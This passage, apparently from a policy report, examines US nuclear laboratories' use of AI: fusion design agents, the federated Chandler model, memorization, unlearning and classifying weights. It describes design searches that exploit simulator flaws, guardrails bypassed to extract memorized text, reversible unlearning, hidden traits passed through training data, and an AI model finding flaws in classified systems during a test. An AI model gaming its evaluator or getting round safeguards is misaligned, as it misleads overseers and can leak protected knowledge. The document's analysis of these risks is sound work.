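Aires Tide is also very different from a warhead. The AI helped with structure, layout and heat, which are ordinary problems in aerospace engineering, and no published account describes it working on the nuclear part of a weapon. Sandia says the vehicle was a concept demonstrator "and not for production", so the team did not have to prove that it would still work after decades in storage. Williams concedes that warheads take years to develop and that no "silver bullet" is likely. Aires Tide is fair evidence that AI and 3D printing together can make test equipment much more quickly, but weak evidence that AI can speed up the design of nuclear weapons.

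### A design assistant for fusion fuel

Some of the laboratories' unclassified research is closer to weapons physics. In inertial confinement fusion, powerful lasers or other drivers squeeze a small capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse and release energy. Livermore studies it as a future source of power and as part of its work for NNSA.

Designing a capsule requires searching through many possible designs, because small changes to the thickness or shape of a layer can decide whether the fuel ignites. Each detailed simulation takes a lot of computing. Livermore's Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA), a group of cooperating AI agents, is meant to help with this search. It connects language models to MARBL, a Livermore program that simulates several kinds of physics at once in three dimensions, and it runs on El Capitan, according to Buntz (2025), in *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target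 design*.

*Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes the system's four parts. One agent does "inverse design", starting from the result the scientist wants and looking for a capsule that would produce it. A second agent prepares the simulations, and a third manages the computing jobs. The fourth part, called Professor, is a smaller machine-learning model that imitates the simulation. After training on enough finished runs, it can estimate a new capsule's behavior much faster than a full simulation can. The design agent proposes a change, checks Professor's estimate, reasons about what went wrong and tries again, all without human intervention. The researchers report that this process converged on "high-performing and robust designs".

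This is the same arrangement Turner described for Aires Tide, applied to much harder physics. A laboratory could connect the agents to any simulation that takes a file of settings and returns results, including a secret one that has nothing to do with fusion capsules. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the MADA team already includes collaborators from Los Alamos and Sandia. Jon Belof, the Livermore physicist who leads the project, traces it to a 2019 question about what would happen "if you combine AI with shockwave physics".

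But success with fusion capsules would not automatically carry over to weapons, because scientists can't check the results in the same way. MADA's designs are evaluated with a simulation or a model that imitates it. A program that searches thousands of designs for the highest score will tend to find ones that the simulation overrates. This is manageable in fusion research, because Livermore can build a promising capsule and fire lasers at it. Without explosive tests, the designers of a new warhead could check its full explosion only against simulations and old test records, which describe other designs. There is less reason to trust a search's results as it moves further from tested weapons.

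The fusion work makes it plausible that agents could do much of the routine labor of weapon design, such as setting up simulations and sorting their results, but it doesn't show that a laboratory could certify the agents' designs.

### What officials want AI for

When o3 began running on Venado in August 2025, officials described modest aims. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting head, said in a Los Alamos National Laboratory announcement that the agency was using its computing power to analyze diagnostic data, improve experiments and run its facilities better. A Department of Energy fact sheet similarly describes the national security goal of Genesis as keeping the stockpile safe and reliable and developing materials for defense sooner. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* lists "stockpile modernization" among the lab's uses of AI, alongside fusion and energy research.

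By the summer of 2026 officials were talking about new weapons. Sandia presented Aires Tide as a step toward creating "new weapons systems at far less time and expense". Williams, who took over from Robbins, told Fox News in June that the United States was in an "AI capabilities race with China", in a story WFMD carried as *Trump admin unveils 11-foot-tall, AI-designed nuclear test flight vehicle* (2026). In September Williams wrote that NNSA's leaders want to devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons beyond the program of record", meaning weapons the government has not formally planned.

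Williams argues for this on grounds of deterrence. If the United States can quickly build "bespoke nuclear weapons" to answer whatever a rival invents, the rival gains nothing by inventing it. Williams therefore calls the competition a race in capabilities, not an arms race.

This might work if rivals respond by giving up, but they could just as well respond by acquiring the same ability, as the US government's own reasoning suggests. In its July list of challenges, the government justifies faster weapon design by citing the "clear intent" of adversaries to speed up their own, and concludes that the United States "cannot risk falling behind". If the US government reacts this way to faster design abroad, Russia and China will probably react the same way to faster design in the United States. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think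 tank, summarizes one aim of the program as "deploying more and better nuclear weapons".

Officials also insist on human control. Williams says AI can be used "virtuously" to design and build warheads, but only the president can decide to launch them. Herbert Lin, a senior research scholar at Stanford University, agrees that the fear of AI launching weapons is misplaced, and told Scientific American that nobody in the military or the National Security Council is proposing to allow it.

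Lin sees AI in weapons laboratories as the next step in a long history. "AI is just another way of doing computers," Lin said, and computers can be applied to everything in weapons. Los Alamos's use of calculating machines since 1943 strongly supports this view. But the view also poses a problem for anyone who wants to ban AI help with weapons, because it implies that no natural line separates the banned tool from the ordinary simulations that stewardship has depended on for decades.

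A traditional simulation is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to set it up or read the results. Aires Tide and MADA both used AI for those jobs, which seems like an important difference. If that kind of help works for weapon codes, a stolen copy of the whole system, including the AI, would be more useful to an inexperienced thief than the codes alone, while an experienced designer would mainly save time.

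Lin expects AI to find useful things in the old test archive, but worries that many people treat it as "an oracle that can tell you truth". The worry applies most to judging whether an attack is under way, when there is little time to check an answer. Sokhansanj is more concerned about the rest of Genesis. Faster science could produce dangerous results, such as a recipe for a biological weapon, in fields with much weaker secrecy than nuclear weapons. Sokhansanj wants the department to spend some of the program's resources on countermeasures and cybersecurity. Sokhansanj and Arnold noted that the executive order had not settled who could use the platform or how the department would vet them. They also asked what rules would cover a private scientist who takes a federal model and does the laboratory work elsewhere.

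## Training a model on a laboratory's own data

The three weapons laboratories run finished models such as OpenAI's o3, and since 2025 they have also been training their own model, Chandler, on documents that AI companies have never had.

### Why a commercial model falls short

Carlson (2026), one of Chandler's developers at Sandia, argues for the model in a talk, *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*. The Department of Energy's internal data isn't on the internet, so, Carlson says, models trained on the internet are of limited use for questions about it. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project, told Sandia Lab News (*Three national security laboratories, one AI model*) that commercial models "often fall short" on questions relevant to NNSA's mission. Neither gave examples or test scores. The complaint is plausible, since a model cannot have learned the contents of a report it was never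 trained on. But public models may also fall short because their guardrails make them refuse to answer, and the laboratories have not said how much of the problem this explains.

Retrieval is the simpler remedy, and Los Alamos already uses it. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot on the laboratory's classified network that searches more than two million documents. Some come from the closed Colorado plant that once made most of the plutonium cores for US weapons. The team calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalog eight decades of papers. Software now turns the scans into text, and language models summarize each document and pick keywords for weapons experts to review. When a researcher asks about weapon design or production, Terrier returns results from the relevant documents rather than a general answer written by AI. The developers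 also had to make sure that users see only files they have the clearance and the "need-to-know" to read.

Terrier works on files that Los Alamos already holds. Carlson argues for training on the grounds that the laboratories can't easily share their data with each other, which limits retrieval, but would all benefit from the knowledge in it. A model trained at all three sites could spread that knowledge without the laboratories exchanging documents. However, if the weights contain enough information from one laboratory to be useful at another, they may also contain some of the information that the sharing restrictions were meant to protect.

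Training also limits the choice of model, because a laboratory can only train one whose weights it is free to alter. In practice this has meant open-weight models, so a scientist may have to choose between a stronger commercial model that retrieves the laboratory's files and a weaker one trained on them, though a laboratory can add retrieval to the weaker model too.

### The models and the data

Sandia leads the project, and NNSA's program for simulation and computing pays for it. The laboratories had a prototype by December 2025 and named it after a city in Arizona that they treat as a symbolic midpoint between the three sites. Sandia's project page, *ASC Federated Models*, describes the aim as models for "ND applications", which almost certainly means nuclear deterrence. Sandia hopes the models will shorten modernization work that now takes over a decade.

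The developers started with Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models in three sizes, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and continued pretraining them on new text. They later added Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model from the chip company Nvidia.

The team had two bodies of text. One was about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of scientific papers posted since January 2024 on arXiv, a public archive. The Llama models' training data ended in December 2023, so it did not include these papers. Because the papers are public, the team could put all of them on one machine, train a model there in the ordinary way, and compare it with one trained at three sites. The laboratories couldn't make that comparison with restricted data, because they can't pool their files. Even the public papers were awkward to prepare, because equations, figures and references do not convert neatly into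 plain text.

The second body of text was what Carlson calls "actual data from three labs". The three laboratories contributed unequal amounts. Sandia's first batch was about 150 million tokens, or roughly a thousand books.

Besides Chandler, another model adapted to a weapons laboratory's own field is an assistant for fusion research. Los Alamos worked on it with Nvidia, using further pretraining and fine-tuning, according to *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2025). Its intended uses draw on data from two large laser facilities, one of them at a university.

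### Training one model at three sites

In federated training, several sites train copies of one model and exchange weights instead of data. For Chandler it works like this:

1. Each laboratory converts its documents into a format that the training software can read, and keeps them on its own computers.
2. A server at Sandia sends the same starting weights to all three laboratories.
3. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own documents for a while, so the three copies drift apart.
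4. Each laboratory returns its changed weights to the server through an encrypted connection that the laboratory itself opens.
5. The server averages the three sets of weights and sends out the result, and the next round begins.

The standard formula gives each site influence in proportion to its data. For any single weight in the model,

new weight = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the values that the three sites arrived at and n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the amounts of data they trained on. Suppose a weight starts a round at 0.50 and ends it at 0.60 at Sandia, 0.54 at Los Alamos and 0.48 at Livermore. If the sites have equal amounts of data, the new value is 0.54. If Sandia has twice as much as each of the others, it is (2 × 0.60 + 0.54 + 0.48) / 4 = 0.555, closer to Sandia's result. The server does this for all 70 billion weights. For the public papers, which the team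 split evenly, the choice between equal and proportional averaging makes no practical difference. For the laboratories' own data it does, and they have not said which they use.

The timed tests made two passes through the papers in eight rounds, so the sites would have averaged their weights about four times per pass. Frequent averaging keeps the copies from drifting so far apart that their average performs worse than any single copy. The team also considered "swarm learning", in which the server only coordinates the work and a randomly chosen site does the averaging, but this took too much memory for the larger models.

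The laboratories use federated training because of rules about who may hold which documents. They needed a memorandum of understanding between their computing executives even to exchange weights. Copying the documents to one computer would be far less work. Sandia's 150 million tokens would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the weights of the largest model take up more than a hundred gigabytes, and every site sends and receives them in every round. A country with one weapons laboratory, or with looser rules, could train in the ordinary way.

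Keeping the documents on site does not guarantee that they stay private. In *From Pilots to Production*, a review of five federated projects, Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) write, "Federation reduces data movement but not risk," because someone can sometimes reconstruct training data from the weights that sites exchange. They list measuring such leaks among the unsolved problems for models of this size.

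### Training times and failures

Carlson reported how long the team took to train each model on the public papers.

| Model size | Chips in the single-site runs | All papers, one site | Sandia's third of the papers | Federated, three sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4 AMD | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion | 4 Nvidia | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion | 64 AMD | 38 hours | 12 hours | Unfinished in June 2026 |

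In a federated run, each site trains on a third of the papers, so with no delays the run would take about as long as training on Sandia's third alone. It took 4 hours longer for the smallest model and 13 hours longer for the middle one. Some of the extra time may have been spent waiting, since supercomputers run jobs from a queue and the server can't average until the last site has finished. Kotevska and colleagues describe an unclassified project that trained a chemistry model on four other Energy Department supercomputers, where such waits varied unpredictably and could take up most of the total time.

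Memory was the first serious obstacle, because the server has to hold several copies of the model at once on a login computer shared with other users. Carlson says one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 130 gigabytes with each number stored in 32 bits, but at 32 bits it would take 280 gigabytes. The figure fits 16-bit numbers. Nvidia and other makers of the federated software worked with the laboratories to compress the weights before sending them and to stream them from disk a piece at a time. Carlson says memory is no longer a bottleneck.

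The AMD chips also timed out often. Meta's open-source training library was changing so fast that the team struggled to keep a working version, and saving a half-trained model was unreliable. Long runs on many chips are likely to fail at some point, so the developers concluded that the software must keep a record from which a run can restart. They have not solved the problem of keeping the server and the three sites synchronized. The server and sites are idle for most of a complex run but must stay in constant contact, and a lost connection can end the run.

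It is much less clear how good Chandler is. Carlson says that it improved when the team added reinforcement learning, in which another language model grades its answers, at a much higher training cost. But Carlson gives no scores and doesn't compare the federated models with those trained at one site, although that comparison was the reason for using public papers. The chemistry project offers some indirect evidence. Its shared model's loss, a measure of error on test questions, fell from 1.39 to 0.37 over eight rounds, and it beat the models that each site had trained alone. This shows that averaging models can combine what they learned at different sites. But the shared model had an advantage, because the researchers had given each site different kinds of chemistry problems and then tested the models on all of them.

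### Whether the data were classified

The laboratories have been careful in how they describe Chandler's training data. In December 2025 Sandia Lab News referred to "unique datasets that are not easily shareable". The same article quotes Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in NNSA's simulation office, as saying that the agency will need to "train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". It doesn't say that the prototype had been trained on such data. In May 2026 Rajamanickam gave a public talk on federated language models for "Secure NNSA National Security Data", which Sandia Lab News' *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (2026) mentions only briefly. In June Carlson described Chandler's training data as "proprietary".

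In September 2026, Kotevska and colleagues reported that the training system was now "production-ready". They wrote that the laboratories had installed it on larger classified machines, including El Capitan, and then used it to train models on "proprietary data" from all three sites. They added in an appendix that outsiders cannot reproduce "the classified portion" of the work.

The laboratories have therefore very likely trained at least one model on classified data. The system already worked on unclassified machines, so they had little reason to move it to classified ones for data that did not need the protection. They may, however, have moved it because El Capitan is much larger, since a laboratory may put unclassified business records on a classified computer. The "classified portion" could also refer to the machines and not the text. None of the developers has stated publicly that the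 training data were classified, let alone that they included Restricted Data. A drafter should treat training on weapons secrets as something the United States can do and probably has done, but not as an admitted fact.

### What NNSA asked industry for

On December 1, 2025, a week after the Genesis Mission began, NNSA (2025) published a request for information called "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security". The agency invited AI developers, cloud companies, universities and others to reply by January 23. A request for information lets an agency find out what it could buy without committing it to buy anything. NNSA's stated purposes included "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" and improving nonproliferation.

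*Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (2025), a listing on the contract site HigherGov, summarizes a request from NNSA. The agency asked who could fine-tune, train and run models in classified settings, and how to connect the models to its classified supercomputers. It also asked how to combine general-purpose AI with specialized models built on its own data, which areas of deterrence and nonproliferation should come first, how to prepare scientific data for training, how to disguise sensitive details, and what the work would cost. Chandler used free models and the laboratories' own staff, but this request suggests that companies could take part in the training itself.

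NNSA also said it wanted partners to develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". The phrase, which could suggest a program that rewrites itself without limit, seems to have come from Congress. The Department of Energy's *Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), a parallel request for the whole laboratory system, uses nearly the same words. eCALS's *DOE releases request for information on transformational AI models*, a University of Wisconsin notice, traces the plan to Section 50404 of a 2025 law, Public Law 119-21. The plan requires the department to provide the finished models to the scientific community, which it could not do with a model that contained weapons secrets.

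Neither agency defined "self-improving". Slides from 2025 by Timo Bremer, a Livermore computer scientist, suggest a fairly modest meaning. Bremer argues that AI for science is short of data and that improving the models requires "rapid scientific data loops", such as automated laser laboratories that run an experiment every second. In such a loop, a model proposes an experiment, a machine carries it out, and the result becomes training data for the next version of the model. For weapons, the loop would have to run on simulations and small experiments, since there are no explosive tests to learn from. Even this modest version would make a ban harder to write, because if a model's weights change every week, an inspector's finding about what it contains will soon be out of date.

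The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reported in March 2026 that the Defense Department was planning secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, the department had allowed models to be used on such data but not trained on it.

### How much computing it takes

A widely used rule of thumb puts the computing needed to train a language model at 6 FLOP (arithmetic operations) for each parameter and each token. About two of the six go into predicting the next token, and the other four into working out how to adjust the weights. For two passes over Sandia's 150 million tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model, this gives

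6 × 70 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Carlson measured a training speed of 638 tokens per second on each AMD chip. At that speed, 64 chips process the 300 million tokens in about two hours.

Carlson's timings can be used to check this estimate. Sandia's third of the public papers came to 709 million tokens, so two passes on the same 64 chips should have taken 9.7 hours. They took 12, about a quarter longer, presumably because of time spent starting up, saving and recovering from faults. Scaled down from that 12-hour run, the estimate for training on Sandia's own data is about two and a half hours.

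This job needs very little computing. Meta trained the original Llama 3 models on roughly 15 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many as in this example. The job uses 64 AMD chips, and El Capitan has more than 40,000. On 64 of Nvidia's H100s, a common commercial chip, the job would take a little over three hours at the speed Carlson measured. Training on the much larger Terrier archive would take about a week on the same 64 AMD chips, assuming two passes over its two million documents and an average of 5,000 tokens each.

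The calculation covers only the computing needed to train a model on the text. It doesn't show that the model would learn physics from the text or give reliable answers, and the reinforcement learning that improved Chandler would take much more computing. Most of the effort goes into work that FLOP don't measure, such as scanning old reports, correcting the text and getting permission to use it. A state that already has a digital weapons archive has done much of that work. It could then train a downloaded model on weapons data over a weekend, using too little computing to reach a limit meant to catch the training of frontier models.

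## Classifying and guarding a model that has seen secrets

A laboratory that trains a downloaded model on its weapons archive produces a new file of weights that nobody can read and that may contain nuclear secrets. The laboratory has to decide how secret the file is, who may use it, and what to do if one of the training documents should not have been included. A finished model such as o3, which only answers questions about secret files, raises fewer of these problems.

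### What remains after a session

A secret can reach a model in four ways, and each leaves something different behind.

| Exposure | What remains | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone types the secret into a question | Logs, and sometimes temporary copies in the computer's memory | Delete the logs and copies |
| Retrieval finds it in a file | The same, plus a searchable index of the files | Delete the file and its index entries |
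| Fine-tuning on examples that include it | Altered weights, or a small add-on file that modifies them | Go back to the earlier weights, or delete the add-on |
| Continued pretraining on documents that include it | Altered weights, and copies saved during training | Go back to the earlier weights and lose everything else the model learned |

*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the retrieval systems that companies sell to the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. Many of these systems erase the questions and answers at the end of each session. That reduces what a thief could find, but it also destroys the record a security officer would need to catch an employee asking about things outside their job.

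A retrieval program can limit each user to the files their work requires, but a model trained on all the files has no such divisions in its weights. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German. An analyst who works on Iraq, Raymond said, could ask the model for the real names of agents in Asia. Raymond's company prepares files for retrieval systems and so has a commercial reason to stress the problem, but the problem is real. At a weapons laboratory, an engineer cleared for a warhead's electronics could ask about its nuclear part.

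A laboratory could train a separate model for each group of users, but it would lose the connections between distant parts of the archive, which are a main reason for training on the archive.

### How much a model memorizes

A model learns general skills from training, but it also memorizes some of the training text, which a user can occasionally retrieve word for word.

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained hundreds of small models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and estimated that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the largest Chandler model, could store

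70 billion × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 31 gigabytes

The model has enough total capacity to memorize all of Sandia's first batch of training documents, which is less than one gigabyte, but Meta's original training presumably used most of that capacity. Morris and colleagues also found that once a model has been trained on more text than it can hold, it memorizes less of each item and relies more on general patterns.

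Tests on real models show how uneven memorization is. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper et al., 2025) studied Llama 3.1 70B, which is from the same family as Chandler's starting models. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens from a book and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50 exactly. For 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, the chance was at least one in two. The model had memorized very little of most other books.

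Repetition probably explains much of the difference, since copies of Harry Potter and quotations from it are all over the internet. A single test report in a weapons archive would be more like an obscure novel. But an important measurement may appear in hundreds of reports, which makes a model more likely to retain it. The laboratories also train the model on the same documents more than once.

Guardrails make memorized text harder to extract, but they do not remove it. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract the same novel from commercial models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% of the book nearly word for word after they bypassed its guardrails. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 4%, then refused to continue.

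Chandler's developers want to ensure that the model "will not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it", according to Sandia Lab News. They have published no measurements of how close they have come. Even preventing all memorization and replication would not settle whether the model is secret, because secrecy rules protect facts regardless of wording. A model that cannot quote a test report but can correctly explain why the device in it failed can still reveal a secret. Any measurement based on exact wording will therefore understate what a weapons model could give away. A better test would be to ask the model questions that only the secret documents answer, and compare its score with its score before it was trained on them.

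### Whether a laboratory can take knowledge out again

"Unlearning" means changing a trained model to remove particular knowledge. Most methods train the model to give bad answers on the unwanted subject while keeping its other abilities. Afterward the model usually fails questions on that subject, but this doesn't prove the knowledge is gone.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied several unlearning methods to a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of those facts and asked it about the others. The facts were independent of each other, so the retraining could not have taught the model the answers. But the model recovered 88% of its original accuracy, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Someone who stole an "unlearned" weapons model and already knew a few of its secrets could retrain it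 on those to try to recover the rest.

A more thorough approach is to train a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one. The fresh model picks up the behavior but has never had the hidden knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues tested a version of this on small models. The resulting models resisted relearning about as well as models retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, and training them took 60–80% as much computing.

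Leaving secret material out of the training data works best. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted attempts to teach them the subject through up to 300 million tokens of further training, but they could still use the missing information when it was in their input. For a weapons laboratory, this is a point in favor of retrieval, since a model without secrets in its weights can still work with a secret document.

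A laboratory that needs to remove a document from its own model can more simply delete the trained weights, take the original downloaded model and repeat the continued pretraining without the document. For a batch of text the size of Sandia's, this pretraining would take a few hours on 64 chips. The laboratory would also have to repeat any later training, and find and delete every copy of the old weights, including those at the other two sites. Such quick retraining also limits what an international ban could achieve by ordering a state to destroy a weapons model, because the state could make another one as long as it kept its digital archive.

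### How US rules would classify the weights

The Department of Energy's rules for nuclear secrets are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Their definitions are broad enough to cover an AI model, though they don't mention one. The rules define "information" as facts, data or knowledge, separate from whatever carries them, and "matter" as the carrier, in any physical or electronic form. Classified matter is anything that "contains or reveals classified information".

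A file of weights is matter, and it is classified if the model can answer a question with Restricted Data that it learned in training, because the weights then reveal that data. This is true even if nobody can find the data by inspecting the numbers. The o3 weights that OpenAI delivered to Los Alamos would not become classified in this way just because scientists asked the model about secret files. The laboratory would probably still guard its copy as secret, because the disk has been in a classified computer.

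Weights from continued pretraining on secret documents are harder to classify, because the model might have absorbed only the style of the reports. Until a reviewer has examined something that may contain Restricted Data, its holder must protect it at the highest level and category of information it might contain. A model trained on even one Top Secret report would therefore be protected as Top Secret until it was reviewed.

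Classification review does not suit a model. A reviewer, called a derivative classifier, normally compares a document with a classification guide, which lists the facts on a subject that are secret. The Department of Energy (2022) maintained 128 of these guides. Nobody can read a model made of 70 billion numbers in this way. The reviewer could only ask the model questions, and no number of harmless answers would show that the next one would be harmless too. A model trained on secrets will therefore probably keep its initial marking for as long as it exists.

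A laboratory can release part of a secret report by cutting out the secret paragraphs, but it can't do this with a model's weights. Classification rules already cover one similar kind of material, called a compilation. A large collection of similar public facts can be classified because of how complete it is or how someone selected and arranged it. Reviewers never mark individual parts of a compilation as secret or not secret, because it is secret only as a whole.

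The compilation rule also means that a model could be classified even if all its training data was unclassified. If a laboratory trained a model on every unclassified report about one weapon component, the model might reveal more than any single report. A reviewer could classify the model if a guide covered that collection of facts. Otherwise the decision would go to the director of the department's Office of Classification.

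These are American rules, and they can change. The U.S. Code requires the government to keep reviewing Restricted Data and to declassify whatever it can publish "without undue risk". In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule that would have made its nuclear classification regulations expire after five years unless the secretary of energy extended them. It withdrew the rule on July 9 after objections, but a companion proposal with the same aim remains open, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If the regulations lapsed, the Atomic Energy Act would still make Restricted Data secret. A ban on models containing "classified" weapons information would let each country decide what the ban covered, so a drafter would do better to describe the weapons knowledge that models may not contain.

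### Answers that combine public facts

Each answer a model gives on a classified network is new matter, and the laboratory has to protect it until someone reviews it. This causes little trouble until a scientist wants to publish a result or move code to an unclassified computer. If no guide covers the subject, the question goes to the Office of Classification, which has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance applies and up to 90 to report a decision on new information. In the meantime, the laboratory must protect the answer as at least Secret. Congress and the department designed this system for reports written by people, but a model can produce thousands of answers in a day.

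The rules also cover "association", in which two or more unclassified facts become classified when combined. Language models are good at combining facts from different sources. In February 2024 the Pentagon's task force on language models was preparing a classification guide partly for this reason, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024). The task force's commander, Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, gave the example of scattered security details that together show where a military unit will be and when. Maintenance manuals can cause the same problem. Lugo added that it may be unclear whether a model's output is true. A reviewer who releases a model's invented weapon design because it wouldn't work gives readers information about which designs would.

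In the best-known American legal case on combining public facts, the government sued in 1979 to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written the article after interviewing scientists and Department of Energy employees. The government argued that even if the separate facts were public, the article was dangerous because it presented concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. The judge, with some reluctance, granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked publication while the case continued.

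No higher court decided whether the order was lawful. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article in November. The case shows that the government was willing to apply the Atomic Energy Act to a private writer and that one judge agreed. It also shows that an order against one publisher achieves little once other people can put the same facts together.

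### Whether a private model's answer is secret at birth

Suppose a public AI model, trained only on public text, derives a fact about weapon design that the government keeps secret. Lawyers could argue about whether the answer is Restricted Data from the moment it appears.

Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, see a high chance that a court would treat a model's synthesis of public facts as classified. The Atomic Energy Act makes no exception for people who never saw a secret document. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified the work. The act's criminal penalties apply only to someone who intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe the data will be used to injure it. But Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in the *Progressive* case inferred this from how harmful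 the article was, and that AI companies have publicly warned that their models might help with weapons.

The department's regulations, however, suggest that private information is not secret from birth. They allow the department to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data only through a written decision by the secretary or deputy secretary of energy, who cannot delegate it. The department must then publish a notice that the decision exists. If private information were already secret, this decision would be largely unnecessary. But a regulation can't narrow an act of Congress, and these same regulations establish the presumption that new information is secret.

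The First Amendment's protection of free speech complicates any attempt to enforce the broad reading. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that it probably covers text that people produce with a language model but probably not the model's weights. They also think that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", an order that blocks publication in advance, which American courts very rarely allow.

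The regulations are the better guide to what officials would do, but a company would be unwise to rely on them because a prosecutor could still cite the act. The dispute hardly matters for the weapons laboratories, because they work under government contract and the presumption of secrecy clearly applies to what they produce. If o3 gave the same answer on Venado and on OpenAI's public service, the Venado copy would be presumed secret immediately, while classifying the public copy would require a cabinet secretary's signature. A scientist at Los Alamos who noticed the match could not tell OpenAI, because the rules forbid people with access to nuclear secrets from confirming what appears in public.

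Zhang and Henderson also suggest that publicly downloadable weights could be "born secret" if they hold nuclear information that people can retrieve, while for a model behind a company's filters, perhaps only the outputs would be. This distinction describes the risk well, because nobody can recall or filter a model that thousands of people have downloaded. It fits the legal definition less well, because a filter doesn't change what the weights contain, just as a locked safe doesn't declassify the document inside it.

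They recommend that the government publish thresholds for when a model raises these questions. The closest existing guidance is the Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy for its staff. It applies existing secrecy rules to training data, prompts and outputs. Staff who are unsure whether an input is classified must ask a classification officer before using it, and if controlled data appears in an output, they must follow the usual procedure for a leak. The policy has no guidance on how to classify weights. It also exempts research and any AI that is part of a national security system, and these exemptions probably cover most of the models relevant here.

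A more specific guide may exist. Lugo said in 2024 that an interagency team was writing one for the whole government. The department's rules restrict even unclassified nuclear guides to people who need them for their work, so outsiders might not hear of it.

### How the knowledge could get out

**Theft of the weights.** The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model fit on a thumb drive, while copying a paper archive of tens of millions of items would take years. A model trained on the archive would contain only part of it, with errors, but a thief could use the model to get explanations of that material without knowing which documents to look for. CSIS notes that unreleased weights are already a target for spies because they save a rival the cost of training. Weapons knowledge would give spies another reason to steal them.

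**Insiders.** An employee with legitimate access can ask a trained model about subjects outside their work and memorize or write down the answers. Logging questions, limiting their number, and searching people at the door all help.

**Copying between networks.** Files are routinely copied into a classified network, and the laboratory can scan them first. Copying files out is more dangerous because someone has to confirm that they contain no secrets. Nobody can confirm this for trained weights, so the sensible rule is to never move a model off the classified network where it was trained. An air gap does not stop every attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian enrichment plant with no internet connection, and most likely arrived on a USB drive.

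If a company helps to train a model on secret data, its engineers may see the data or the model's answers. The Decoder reports that under the Pentagon's plan for such training, company employees would need security clearances to get access, and the government would keep ownership of the data. Clearances reduce the risk of betrayal, but they do less to prevent an engineer from returning to work on the company's public models with a better idea of which questions matter.

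**Outputs that train other models.** Developers often use a strong model to write training examples for a weaker one. If a laboratory did this with a weapons model and released the examples, secrets could pass into an open-weight model that anyone can download. Reviewers would catch an example that stated a secret outright, but they might miss a thousand examples that revealed one only in combination. Examples can also pass on traits that a reader can't see in them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues had a model with a preference, such as a liking for owls, write lists of numbers. A second copy of the same original model picked up the preference after training on the lists. This worked for simple traits, but nobody has shown that it can transmit something as detailed as a weapon design.

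CSIS also warns that even a failed theft could be dangerous. A hacker who breaks into a laboratory's unclassified AI systems may want only a company's trade secrets, but the US government could mistake the intrusion for spying on its nuclear forces and respond much more harshly. CSIS recommends, among other measures, strict identity checks for the planned cloud for scientific data and keeping the most sensitive data at the laboratories. Both are sensible, but they would do little against an insider.

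AI models are also making computers easier to attack. In June 2026 an anonymous US official told the Associated Press that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, but cautioned that it could not necessarily exploit them that quickly (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a hearing on June 11, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and attributing this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency. The agency declined to comment.

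The two accounts describe very different levels of danger. The systems in the official's account might still have withstood a real attack, because a flaw may be unreachable from outside or useless without a second flaw, whereas those in Warner's account would not have. The official's statement is more specific about what happened, and Warner was repeating what someone else had said. Constantin (2026) stresses in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that this was an authorized exercise, not an outside breach. The official did not identify the systems, so the test is not direct evidence about Venado or El Capitan.

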